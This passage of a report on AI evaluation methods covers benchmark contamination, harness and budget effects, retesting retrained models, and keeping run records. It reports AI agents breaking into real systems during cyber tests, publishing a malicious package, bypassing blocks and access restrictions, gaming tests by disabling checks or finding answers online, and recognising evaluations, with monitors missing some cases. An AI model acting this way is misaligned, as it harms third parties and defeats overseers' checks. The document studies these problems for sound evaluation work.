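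In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison using TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They wrote a new version of part of the test and gave both versions to three models that predate TruthfulQA. The scores differed by 1 to 3 points, well within the margins of error. They also checked that neither people nor a trained classifier could pick out the new questions, and that the two sets were similar in meaning. Twenty newer models then took both versions, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the public one. The difference was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 13.1 for GPT-3.5.

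Passing these checks doesn't prove that the two versions are equally hard. For two of the older models, the margin of error on the difference was 7 to 8 points, so the checks could have missed a real difference of several points. A difference of that size is too small to explain the largest gaps but could account for part of them. The checks can still catch a poor match. Haimes and colleagues applied them to GSM1k, new arithmetic problems that other researchers wrote to match the GSM8K benchmark, and found that the two sets were distinguishable.

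The researchers left out the TruthfulQA questions that its designers had selected using a version of GPT-3. The designers had removed many questions that this version answered correctly, which made the remaining ones unusually hard for GPT-3 models. Writing new questions to match them would have required the same version of GPT-3, which was no longer available.

Often there is no suitable reference model. In a dataset of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, Xiao and Cheng found that nine benchmarks had no model old enough to rule out exposure. A larger dataset of 69 models included some that were old enough, but they were so much weaker than the others that the estimated effect of exposure on one benchmark was positive or negative depending on how the researchers averaged the items. They got a stable estimate only for a benchmark from the middle of the period, which had models of similar ability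 from before and after its release. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a reasonably strong checkpoint from just before each test's release. *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests using a panel of older models and rating each item by the share of them that pass it, so that the comparison depends less on the peculiarities of one model.

Opoku and Banahene's method doesn't need an older model. They write control questions that have never been public and then reword those too. If the new model scores 4 points lower on the reworded controls, rewording alone probably accounts for a drop of about 4 points, and only a larger drop on the public test suggests exposure. The evaluator has to assume that rewording affects the controls and the public questions about equally, so Opoku and Banahene report how the conclusion changes as they relax this assumption. In an audit of five open models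 on 400 questions, they found no sign of inflation. But their rule for declaring a model contaminated would have detected a planted advantage of 10 points in only 5% to 11% of audits, so this is weak evidence that the models were uncontaminated.

### When the replacement is faulty

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a cleaner replacement. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

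An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code then examined each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review judged 249 to be broken. Some tasks had hidden tests that required details the instructions did not mention, while others had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. Reviewers looked closely only at flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the rest.

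These figures also cast doubt on the best model's score of 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes must have been on broken tasks. The engineers' count raises that minimum to 105. Lax tests explain some of these passes, but OpenAI estimated that only 4.1% of the benchmark had them in the first review and 9.4% in the second, or about 30 and 69 tasks. In the remaining cases, the model may have worked out the unstated requirement from the surrounding code or remembered the original solution.

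The SWE-bench Pro test environment also leaked answers. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific model of the same name, reports that the model's developers had to modify the official files because agents could find the correct solutions in the record of past changes to the code. An evaluator who had switched to SWE-bench Pro to avoid memorised answers could therefore have given a model credit for solutions it had copied.

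None of this shows how much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% reflects better programming, but the private sets could help answer that. If older and newer models were tested on both the public and the commercial problems, the excess gap would show whether the public score had risen suspiciously fast. Faulty tasks would distort the result unless they were about equally common in both sets, so someone would have to audit the private problems first.

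### The cost of keeping items unseen

Each use of a sealed form risks a leak through stored prompts, an agent's searches or a published example. If the risk were 5% each time, a form would have about a 60% chance of getting through ten uses without a leak. Publishing a form makes it unreliable for testing models trained afterwards. Haimes and colleagues released their new questions and warn that they are reliable only for models with a training cutoff before January 2024, when parts of the set first appeared online.

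XBOW, a company that builds hacking agents, had penetration-testing firms write original challenges and kept them confidential until it released them, according to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026). The 104 challenges are now public, and Wan took 68 of his 109 basic attack steps from them.

Replacing such items takes experts' time. Liu and colleagues needed 175 hours of work from biologists who could program just to measure how well people do on their three tasks, each with at most ten variations. A new version of the test would need new human scores, or evaluators could no longer tell whether a model outperforms experts. Unless the new version were harder, it would also measure little progress on the two tasks where the best models already score 100%.

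An evaluator can make a reserve of new questions last longer by giving the old version of the test first. If the score is still clearly below the threshold, and exposure can only have raised it, the evaluator does not need to use the new questions. Otherwise, the evaluator can use part of the reserve and save the rest. Testing models with public weights exposes the questions least, because the evaluator can run these models offline on its own computers without sending the questions to anyone else.

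Keeping test items secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI's audit covered the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which leaves 1,134 problems that independent researchers can't inspect. Developers of dangerous-capability tests have a further reason to restrict access, because the questions themselves could help an attacker. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) describes a biosecurity test with 107 evaluations but makes only two paired examples public. Readers can use these to judge the style of the questions, but not to estimate how many have a wrong answer key.

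*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that a company could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a particular private model achieved a stated result on a specified test, without revealing the model's weights. Such a proof would rule out an invented score, but it would not make the score any more meaningful if 30% of the questions were broken. Someone outside the company still has to read the questions. While a test form is in use, a few reviewers can do this under a confidentiality agreement. Once the form has leaked or become too easy, the evaluator can publish it, if its content is safe, so that others can check the results that relied on it.

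## Repeating a test after the model has been retrained or deployed

New test items address the model's exposure to the old ones, but a later run often differs from the first in other ways. The developer may have trained the model further, and the evaluator may have moved to a better harness. If the evaluator reuses the old items and the score rises from 30% to 60% over several months, the cause could be further training, the better harness, or exposure to the test.

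### Separating the model from the harness

Suppose that the old model scored 30% with the old harness, and the new model scores 60% with a new one. To divide up the 30-point rise, the evaluator can run the old model again with the new harness. If it now scores 45%, then

effect of the harness = 45 − 30 = 15 points

effect of the model = 60 − 45 = 15 points

The effect of the model covers every difference between the two sets of weights, including anything the new model has memorized from the test. The evaluator would need new test items to estimate how much of the effect comes from memorization.

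A fourth run, of the new model with the old harness, shows whether the two effects add up. If the new model scores 40% in that run, it beats the old model by 10 points with the old harness and 15 with the new one. The extra 5 points come from combining the new model with the new harness (60 − 45 − 40 + 30 = 5), calculated as in Solomon's four-group design.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes all four results for a test in which models carry out computer tasks in simulated workplaces. The score is the share of runs that end in unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data, so lower is better. The harness changes only in its confirmation policy, the instructions on when the model must ask the user for approval.

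| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Someone who had only Sol's result without the policy and Astra's result with it would see a fall of 15.8 points. If Sol's result with the policy is also available, 10.8 points of the fall can be attributed to the policy and 5.0 to the new model. If Astra's result without the policy is available instead, only 0.4 points can be attributed to the policy and 15.4 to the new model. The two splits differ because the policy prevents mistakes that Astra rarely makes anyway. Both are correct, so the evaluator has to say which comparison the figures come from.

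In capability tests, a better harness may instead help the newer model more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations of Anthropic models and three of OpenAI models on five benchmarks, using the same software, prompts and budgets. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, at least ten times the usual amount, and the models could submit answers repeatedly. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A comparison at a small budget can therefore miss much of the progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at equal budgets.

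The token budget can even affect which model looks better. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. The newer model did better at similar token counts, but its best result was 22.1%, compared with 30.3% for the older model, which used far more tokens to get there. An attacker with plenty of money would care about the best results, and one with little money about the results at similar token counts.

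Keeping the token limit fixed makes scores comparable but can make all of them too low. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task on a set of cyber tasks, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, however, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how their abilities are changing. An evaluator can run the test twice, once with the old limit to measure the trend and once with a higher limit to assess current risk.

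Some parts of a harness change automatically with the model. When Anthropic ran ExploitGym on Claude Opus 5, it used the model under test to judge whether each successful attack had exploited the intended flaw. Replacing the model therefore also replaced the judge, which alone can change a score. Anthropic also gave the models two or six hours per task, and a model that runs on faster hardware can do more under the same time limit.

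### When the model stays the same and the score changes

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model had two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation measured 62.7% with its standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long context. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the higher figure and says in a footnote that the harness changes two settings to match real use more closely and that these changes don't specifically target the benchmark.

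According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the same test. If that score came from the standard harness, 55 of the 92 points between the two models came from the new model and 37 from the new harness. Testing Sol with the new harness would show whether the features help a weaker model as much. Astra's lower score is the right one to compare with other companies' models. Its higher score is more relevant to what a customer can do with Astra, and would be the one to compare with the threshold if this were a dangerous-capability test.

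Changing the items has a similar effect. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, switched to different testing software and estimated 5 hours 20 minutes, 11% higher for the same model. That rise is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval around the first estimate ran from under two hours to more than 20.

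The same revision raised GPT-5's estimate by 56%, from 137 to 214 minutes. METR therefore couldn't convert its old results to the new scale by multiplying them all by one number, and had to measure the old models again. In March 2026 METR also corrected its statistical method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's estimate to 256 minutes, below its first estimate. Anyone comparing a new model with Opus 4.5 needs figures produced with the same version of the tasks and the same statistical method.

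### Old checkpoints and names that cover several versions

METR could remeasure Opus 4.5 because the model was still available. If nobody can run the old model, the evaluator in the first example has only the two scores, 30% and 60%, and can't tell how much of the rise, if any, came from the harness.

If the evaluator has lost the old checkpoint but kept the old harness, they can run the new model with that harness and compare its 40% with the old model's 30%. The harness is therefore worth archiving as well as the model, though it may stop working if it depends on a hosted grading model or on software that it downloads during the test. Without the old checkpoint, the evaluator still can't rerun the old model to check a doubtful first result or use it to compare the difficulty of old and new items.

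A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of coding answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

Both falls were at least partly due to how the researchers tested the models. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers' unchanged checker counted such answers as failures. The first draft of the paper had tested only prime numbers, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that GPT-4 had mostly gone from calling every number prime to calling every number composite. The researchers could compare the two versions because OpenAI still offered the March one under a dated name.

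Dated names help people who use a model through its API, but public results often omit them. OpenAI says its launch comparisons use the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the API and two of its products, which differs slightly from the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says the comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. Sol's scores in its own card and in Astra's card may therefore come from different weights.

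Outside evaluators often test a checkpoint that the developer never releases. Anthropic says AISI tested early checkpoints of Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI says the evaluation company Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra. Repeating either test strictly would require the developer to have kept the checkpoints tested as well as the released model.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models in significant internal use, but it doesn't cover every early checkpoint that an outside evaluator has tested, and it doesn't give outsiders a way to run the stored models. Storage is cheap, because a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. It costs more to keep suitable hardware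 and software available and to protect weights that an attacker would want to steal. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them.

### Repeated attacks on The Last Ones

AISI has tested a series of models on the same simulated company network, called The Last Ones. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attacking agent starts without passwords and has to reach a protected database. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

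AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks in April 2026. The later results come from AISI's May post and the findings in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens in all of these tests.

| Published | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
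| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, early checkpoints | 8 of 10 |

Two of these rows are for models with the same name but different weights. The Decoder reports that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint is the one Anthropic gave to its partners, so the April result describes a model that those partners did not use. AISI concluded that its estimates can change as much with a later version of the same model as with a new release.

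The rise from three to six is, on its own, weak evidence of a real improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 37% of such comparisons, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. Reliably distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes about 42 attempts per checkpoint. A real improvement is more likely given that the newer checkpoint also completed a network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never done. Comparing the average number of steps would use more of the data than counting complete attacks. The April checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

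Opus 5's eight successes are consistent with no improvement over the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint (p ≈ 0.63). AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks. The Decoder reported GPT-5.5's result as 2 of 10 when AISI first tested the model, but AISI's May post gives 3 of 10, with no explanation for the difference.

By July, a new model's training data could have included information about The Last Ones, because AISI had published a paper describing the network and posts about how far models got through it. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it tests models with access to the open internet. If agents attacking The Last Ones had this access, they could have found those publications during an attempt, even if the publications weren't in their training data.

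AISI's April and May posts do not discuss this possibility. On reusing its networks, they mainly discuss whether the networks are still hard enough. In April, AISI warned that networks without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models, and in May it announced new networks and improvements to existing ones. An improved network would need a version number, and AISI would have to rerun some older models on it.

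Results on other networks suggest that exposure did not add much to Opus 5's score on The Last Ones. AISI's newer network, Doing Life, is similar but adds antivirus software and other basic defences. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 there, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5. It was therefore roughly level with them here too. It also failed to complete Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview had solved and AISI had also written about. If reading AISI's publications had helped Opus 5 much, it would probably have done better on Cooling Tower. But that network simulates an industrial control system and requires partly different skills, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect on The Last Ones.

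### Training after a failure and testing again

Developers often retrain a model because it failed a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a difficult cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model stays within the scope of its task. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in a service the model had no permission to attack. Getting that flag takes about as much work as some of the easier ExploitGym problems, so a model stuck on its assigned problem could cheat by going after the easier flag.

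At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The system card puts Sol's rate at 55.4% at its highest reasoning setting, and 59.6% on a slightly updated version of the test. Astra's rate was 0% every time. Sol's rate varied enough that its exact value shouldn't be given much weight, but far too little to explain the difference between the models.

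This test measured only what the model did unprompted, so a result of 0% does not show whether Astra is below a cyber capability threshold. Astra solved 42.4% of the full ExploitGym benchmark, compared with 30.3% for Sol, so it could very probably have reached many of the planted flags if it had tried. A user might also get a different result by instructing the model to attack the service.

The retest would be poor evidence if OpenAI had trained Astra on the test or on close copies of it. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks with planted flags to target this test or to reproduce the Hugging Face incident. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, and it presents the test as a check on whether that training carries over to an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI says it developed this test after the incident, but doesn't say whether training had finished by then.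 It does say it built two other tests after training Astra.

| Test | When OpenAI built it | Failures, GPT-5.6 Sol | Failures, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted flag outside the task's scope | After the Hugging Face incident | 55.4% | 0% |
| A refusal from an automatic reviewer | After Astra's training | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access restriction | After Astra's training | 64% | 19% |

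In the reviewer test, a second model has just blocked a command as unsafe, and the tested model fails if it tries something similar or bypasses the block. In the warnings test, the computer system presents an obstacle, such as a message denying access, and the model fails if it looks for another way to do the same thing. Astra failed this test much less often than Sol, although OpenAI could not have trained it on the items. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the training tasks. Astra still bypassed about one restriction in five, which suggests the improvement is incomplete.

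OpenAI draws a similar conclusion. Six days after the release, it revised the card to explain which tests it had built after training and to add that a zero result does not show that Astra will respect every limit. It describes the results as "some evidence of generalization". The planted-flag test covers only two services in one kind of hacking task. A model could also avoid failing by chance: if it does not fail in n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1% after 300 runs.

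A test by an outside evaluator, AISI, gave a less favourable result. AISI put Astra in simulated cyber evaluations in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked open-source projects outside the task, for example by contributing malicious code under a false identity. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in AISI's later results, Astra, the retrained model, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

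The two sets of results may be compatible. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Astra could have a higher rate because it succeeds more often when it tries. Astra also often considered that its environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. Still, OpenAI's 0% result evidently doesn't hold for every test of whether a model stays in scope.

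Models recognising tests is a problem for OpenAI's own results too. OpenAI suggests treating a result much like a contaminated one if the model reasons about how it will be graded. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being well aligned.

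Choosing test items because the old model failed them also exaggerates improvement. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe, each always fails on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of prompts that the old model fails, the old model fails 100% of the time and the new one 10%, although neither is safer. OpenAI built one set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and designed another set of prompts to get round its earlier models' refusals. It acknowledges that the older models should be expected to score lower on the second set. To reduce the bias, a developer can add prompts that the new model fails, or use an unrelated model to select prompts.

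### What deployment changes

Once a model is in use, its developer has records of real conversations. Training on these records can expose a model to test material, but they can also be used to make a test more realistic. To compare Astra with Sol, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next turn of each conversation, with simulated tool responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's, a difference well beyond chance. The difference was slightly larger (57% fewer flags instead of 53%) when OpenAI left out cases in which either model showed signs of suspecting a test.

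Because the tasks came from ordinary work, OpenAI didn't have to design situations that would provoke a failure. However, each model had its own system prompt, so the comparison covers the prompts as well as the models. OpenAI also warns that its staff use the models differently from the public.

Deployment also adds to the text that the next model may be trained on, because researchers publish flaws they found with the model and users post transcripts. OpenAI was concerned that models had already seen the historical flaws in ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. It therefore made another set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, on which it reports that Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Astra still leads on the recent flaws, so exposure to the old ones is unlikely to explain its whole lead.

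Changes to safeguards can make a deployed model look less capable. OpenAI measured Astra's cyber abilities without its production safeguards, but the released version refuses advanced tasks such as building a working attack. An outsider who reran the test through an ordinary account would get a much lower score, even with the same weights. Safeguards also differ between products. Anthropic lets Claude Opus 5, but not Claude Fable 5, look for flaws in source code. It still blocks Opus 5 from looking for flaws in compiled programs. If a rerun swaps one of these models for the other, the scores will reflect this difference in policy as well as the models' abilities, unless the evaluator has access without safeguards.

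Tools also keep changing after release. At launch, Codex had an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. Anyone who tests Astra in Codex before and after that switch will be using two different harnesses, even if they haven't changed any settings.

OpenAI also put Astra into a new product called dots, in which agents work continuously for a user, and repeated some of its safety tests there. Some results barely changed. For example, the safeguards blocked 92% of requests to develop attacks in both dots and the ordinary set-up. But in a test where an agent comes across a message board full of improper instructions from other agents, Astra interacted with it in 27% of runs in the ordinary set-up and none in dots. The dots policy restricts contact with outside agents, which probably explains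 the difference. A developer therefore can't assume that a safety result from one product holds in another, even when both use the same weights.

### When two scores can be compared

The difference between two scores measures a change in the model only if the evaluator knows which checkpoint produced each score. The items, scoring rules, tools, budgets and safeguards also have to match, or the evaluator has to run one of the models under both sets of conditions to measure the effect of whatever differs. Exposure to the test has to be the same for both models, or small enough to ignore. The difference also has to be larger than random error in the two scores would explain. With ten attempts per model, an evaluator can establish only a very large change.

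A comparison that doesn't meet all these conditions can still be useful if the mismatch works against the conclusion. If a new model scores higher than the old one despite a smaller budget and stricter safeguards, it has almost certainly improved, although the comparison can't show by how much. A higher score with a larger budget doesn't show that the model has improved.

The conditions also depend on what the evaluator wants to compare. A company choosing between two products should test each with the harness it will use, because the harness is part of what it is buying.

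## Records that let others check a result

A stored run can show how a model got its score. For an agent, the main record is the transcript, a log of the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it issued and their results. A rerun produces a new transcript, perhaps on a repaired network, so it can't show whether the model looked up an answer in the original run.

### Anthropic's search of its stored runs

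Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but Irregular had supplied a misconfigured test environment that left the connection open. The earliest of the six runs dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

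Rerunning the tests would probably not have revealed this, because it happened in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Once someone had closed the connection, no rerun could have reached a real system.

The first search also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of a search method. A method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

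In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, as the model's written reasoning suggested. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. It had shown separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 each piece of output from one run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

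Some of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers load a transcript up to a chosen step, edit it and let the model continue. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Anthropic resampled from the point just before the model committed to this plan, adding signs that the internet was real. About 88% of continuations then included a statement that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but the model went ahead with the plan about as often as before.

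Resampling can also show whether a single run was typical. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it carried on in most of the resampled continuations, so it may have stopped only by chance. This method needs the old checkpoint as well as the transcript. It can't reproduce the original conditions exactly, because another model has to simulate the replies from the network. The model under test may also continue the bad behaviour simply because it is already in the transcript.

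### Searching transcripts for cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has searched its old transcripts for passes that don't reflect the ability a test is meant to measure. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, gives the following rates, which are minimums because the search may have missed cases.

| Test | How models passed | Share of runs |
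|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Found the flag or a published solution online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks using known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These averages hide differences between models. CAISI found that o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, had passed five SWE-bench tasks by disabling checks or writing code that worked only for the tests. The model attempted 498 tasks once each, so these five passes could have added about one percentage point to its score. None of the other four models did the same.

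CAISI used language models to review the transcripts, and people checked the cases the models flagged. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with model reviewers that flag too much and then refining their instructions. Giving the models the intended solution made them much more reliable.

Automated reviewers have known weaknesses. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide by AISI, CAISI, METR and others, reports promising results in detecting explicit signs of cheating but suggests that subtle signs are harder to detect. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which check a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

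Transcripts are also much better at revealing answers that a model found during a run than answers it remembered from training. A model that remembers a solution can write it down without looking anything up, and the transcript may look like skilled work. Evaluators cannot assume that the transcript is intact, either. Angulo and colleagues note that the transcripts in the Hugging Face case had been altered. Evaluators can check transcripts against a network log kept on a separate machine.

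### What to keep

A commentary in SC Media describes a hypothetical evaluator who discovers, three months after a test, that the harness was misconfigured. The evaluator might be unable to tell which runs were affected, because the logs had expired or nobody had recorded each run's configuration. The commentary proposes keeping a dated record of every run and giving customers a contractual right to have their old runs checked against any serious defect found later.

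Checking for exposure as well requires a longer list.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint identity | Confirming which weights produced the score, and rerunning them if the developer kept them |
| Harness version, including tools, budgets, safeguards and actual network access | Finding every run that a fault affected |
| The items, or a cryptographic fingerprint of them | Confirming that two runs used the same items |
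| Full transcripts, with separate network logs | Looking for copied answers, broken tasks and escapes |
| Scoring code and any grading model | Scoring old answers under new rules |
| Training cutoff, covering every stage of training | Ruling out training on items written later |
| A dated log of who and what has seen each item | Scoring exposed and unexposed items separately |

The record of network access has to come from a check of the network, because the actual setting can differ from the intended one, as it did in Anthropic's incidents. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified didn't clearly specify a setting, so CAISI had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to learn that they ran the benchmark without internet access.

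A hash is a fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. An evaluator can publish the hashes of test items before a test and the items themselves years later, so that anyone can confirm that they match. Short answers need extra protection because an outsider can hash every possibility, such as all 10,000 four-digit numbers, and find the one that matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random text to each item before hashing it and keeping that text secret until the items are public. If each item is hashed separately, correcting a typo in one doesn't make the whole test look new. A matching hash confirms that the items are the same but can't show whether anyone has seen them.

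Here is a record for an invented evaluation called Saltmarsh, in which a model attacks a simulated water company. The evaluator had tested an older model in March.

| Field | Entry for the second run, 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Model K, build 0914, weights hash 7c1e… |
| Harness | Version 2.3; 5 million tokens per attempt; internet blocked and the block tested that morning |
| Items | 40 tasks; all hashes match March |
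| Transcripts | 200 (five attempts per task); network log on a separate server |
| Scoring code | Version 1.4; March used 1.3 |
| Training cutoff | 30 June 2026, according to the developer |
| Exposure log | 3 February: three staff wrote the tasks. 12 March: older model tested on its developer's servers, prompts stored for 30 days. 20 May: a conference talk, later posted online, showed task 17 |
| Use of items in training | Unknown: the developer has not searched its data |
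| Result | 92 of 200 attempts passed (46%) |

Suppose the older model scored 30% in March and Model K now scores 46%. Running the new scoring code on the older model's stored answers raises its score to 33%, so three of the 16 points between the two scores come from the scoring rules. Model K may have learned the solution to task 17 from the talk, which took place before its training cutoff, and it passed that task on all five attempts. Without task 17, it passed 87 of 195 attempts, or 44.6%, so the known leak made little difference. The evaluator still doesn't know whether the developer stored the March prompts for longer than it promised and trained on them.

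### A contamination record in which "unknown" is an answer

Angulo and colleagues, whose five routes to an answer appeared earlier, propose attaching a short form to every published score. It has four fields:

- results for subgroups of items, with the number of items in each
- the harness, budget and number of attempts
- the controls against each of the five routes
- whether the evaluator has published a procedure for generating new items

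For each route, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An "unknown" should come with a reason: nobody outside the developer could check, the evaluator didn't check, or the answer is confidential. These reasons call for different responses, since an evaluator can go back and review transcripts it skipped, but only the developer can search the training data.

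Each run needs its own entry on the form because a model may find the answers in one run and not in another. In one example, the evaluator switched off the network, reviewed the transcripts and entered "controlled" for answers found during the run. But nobody had monitored whether the model broke out of the test environment, so under the form's rules the entry should be "unknown". The program that checks the forms flags this error.

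Angulo and colleagues also had two readers check how much of this information is already public in system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Of the 38 documents in the results, 13% fully described the harness and budget, 5% fully described controls against training on the items, and none addressed all five routes. These percentages are rough because the readers did not always agree. On the question about answers found during a run, they agreed in only 55% of the documents they compared, and they often differed over whether the question applied.

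The form relies on the evaluator's own account, so a false "controlled" can go unnoticed. It doesn't cover cheating that exploits the scoring program, and none of its four fields records who has seen each item and when. For Saltmarsh, the form would show that exposure through training was uncontrolled or unknown, but a reader would need the log to know that task 17 was the one to remove.

### The reporting standard for model reports

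McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a company should disclose when it publishes the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. A report should state:

- the threat that the test relates to, and what score would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability
- the number and type of items, an example with a response, and the scoring method
- the exact model version, the safeguards in place, and how the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance
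- average or maximum scores, the uncertainty, and the number of runs
- how people performed, or why a comparison with people would not be suitable
- the company's conclusions, what evidence would overturn them, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release

Much of this would help someone plan a rerun. But the checklist doesn't cover whether the model had seen the test, when its training data ended, or who else had received the questions. A company could satisfy the checklist with a test its model had trained on. Publishing an example test item also exposes it, so it makes sense to choose one the evaluator is ready to drop.

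Angulo and colleagues designed their form to accompany a fuller record such as this one, which would supply the run counts and uncertainty that the form omits. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also leaves a gap in its best-practice document. It excludes tests of agents, the models most able to find answers during a run, though it says that many of the practices apply to those tests.

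### European and company rules

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

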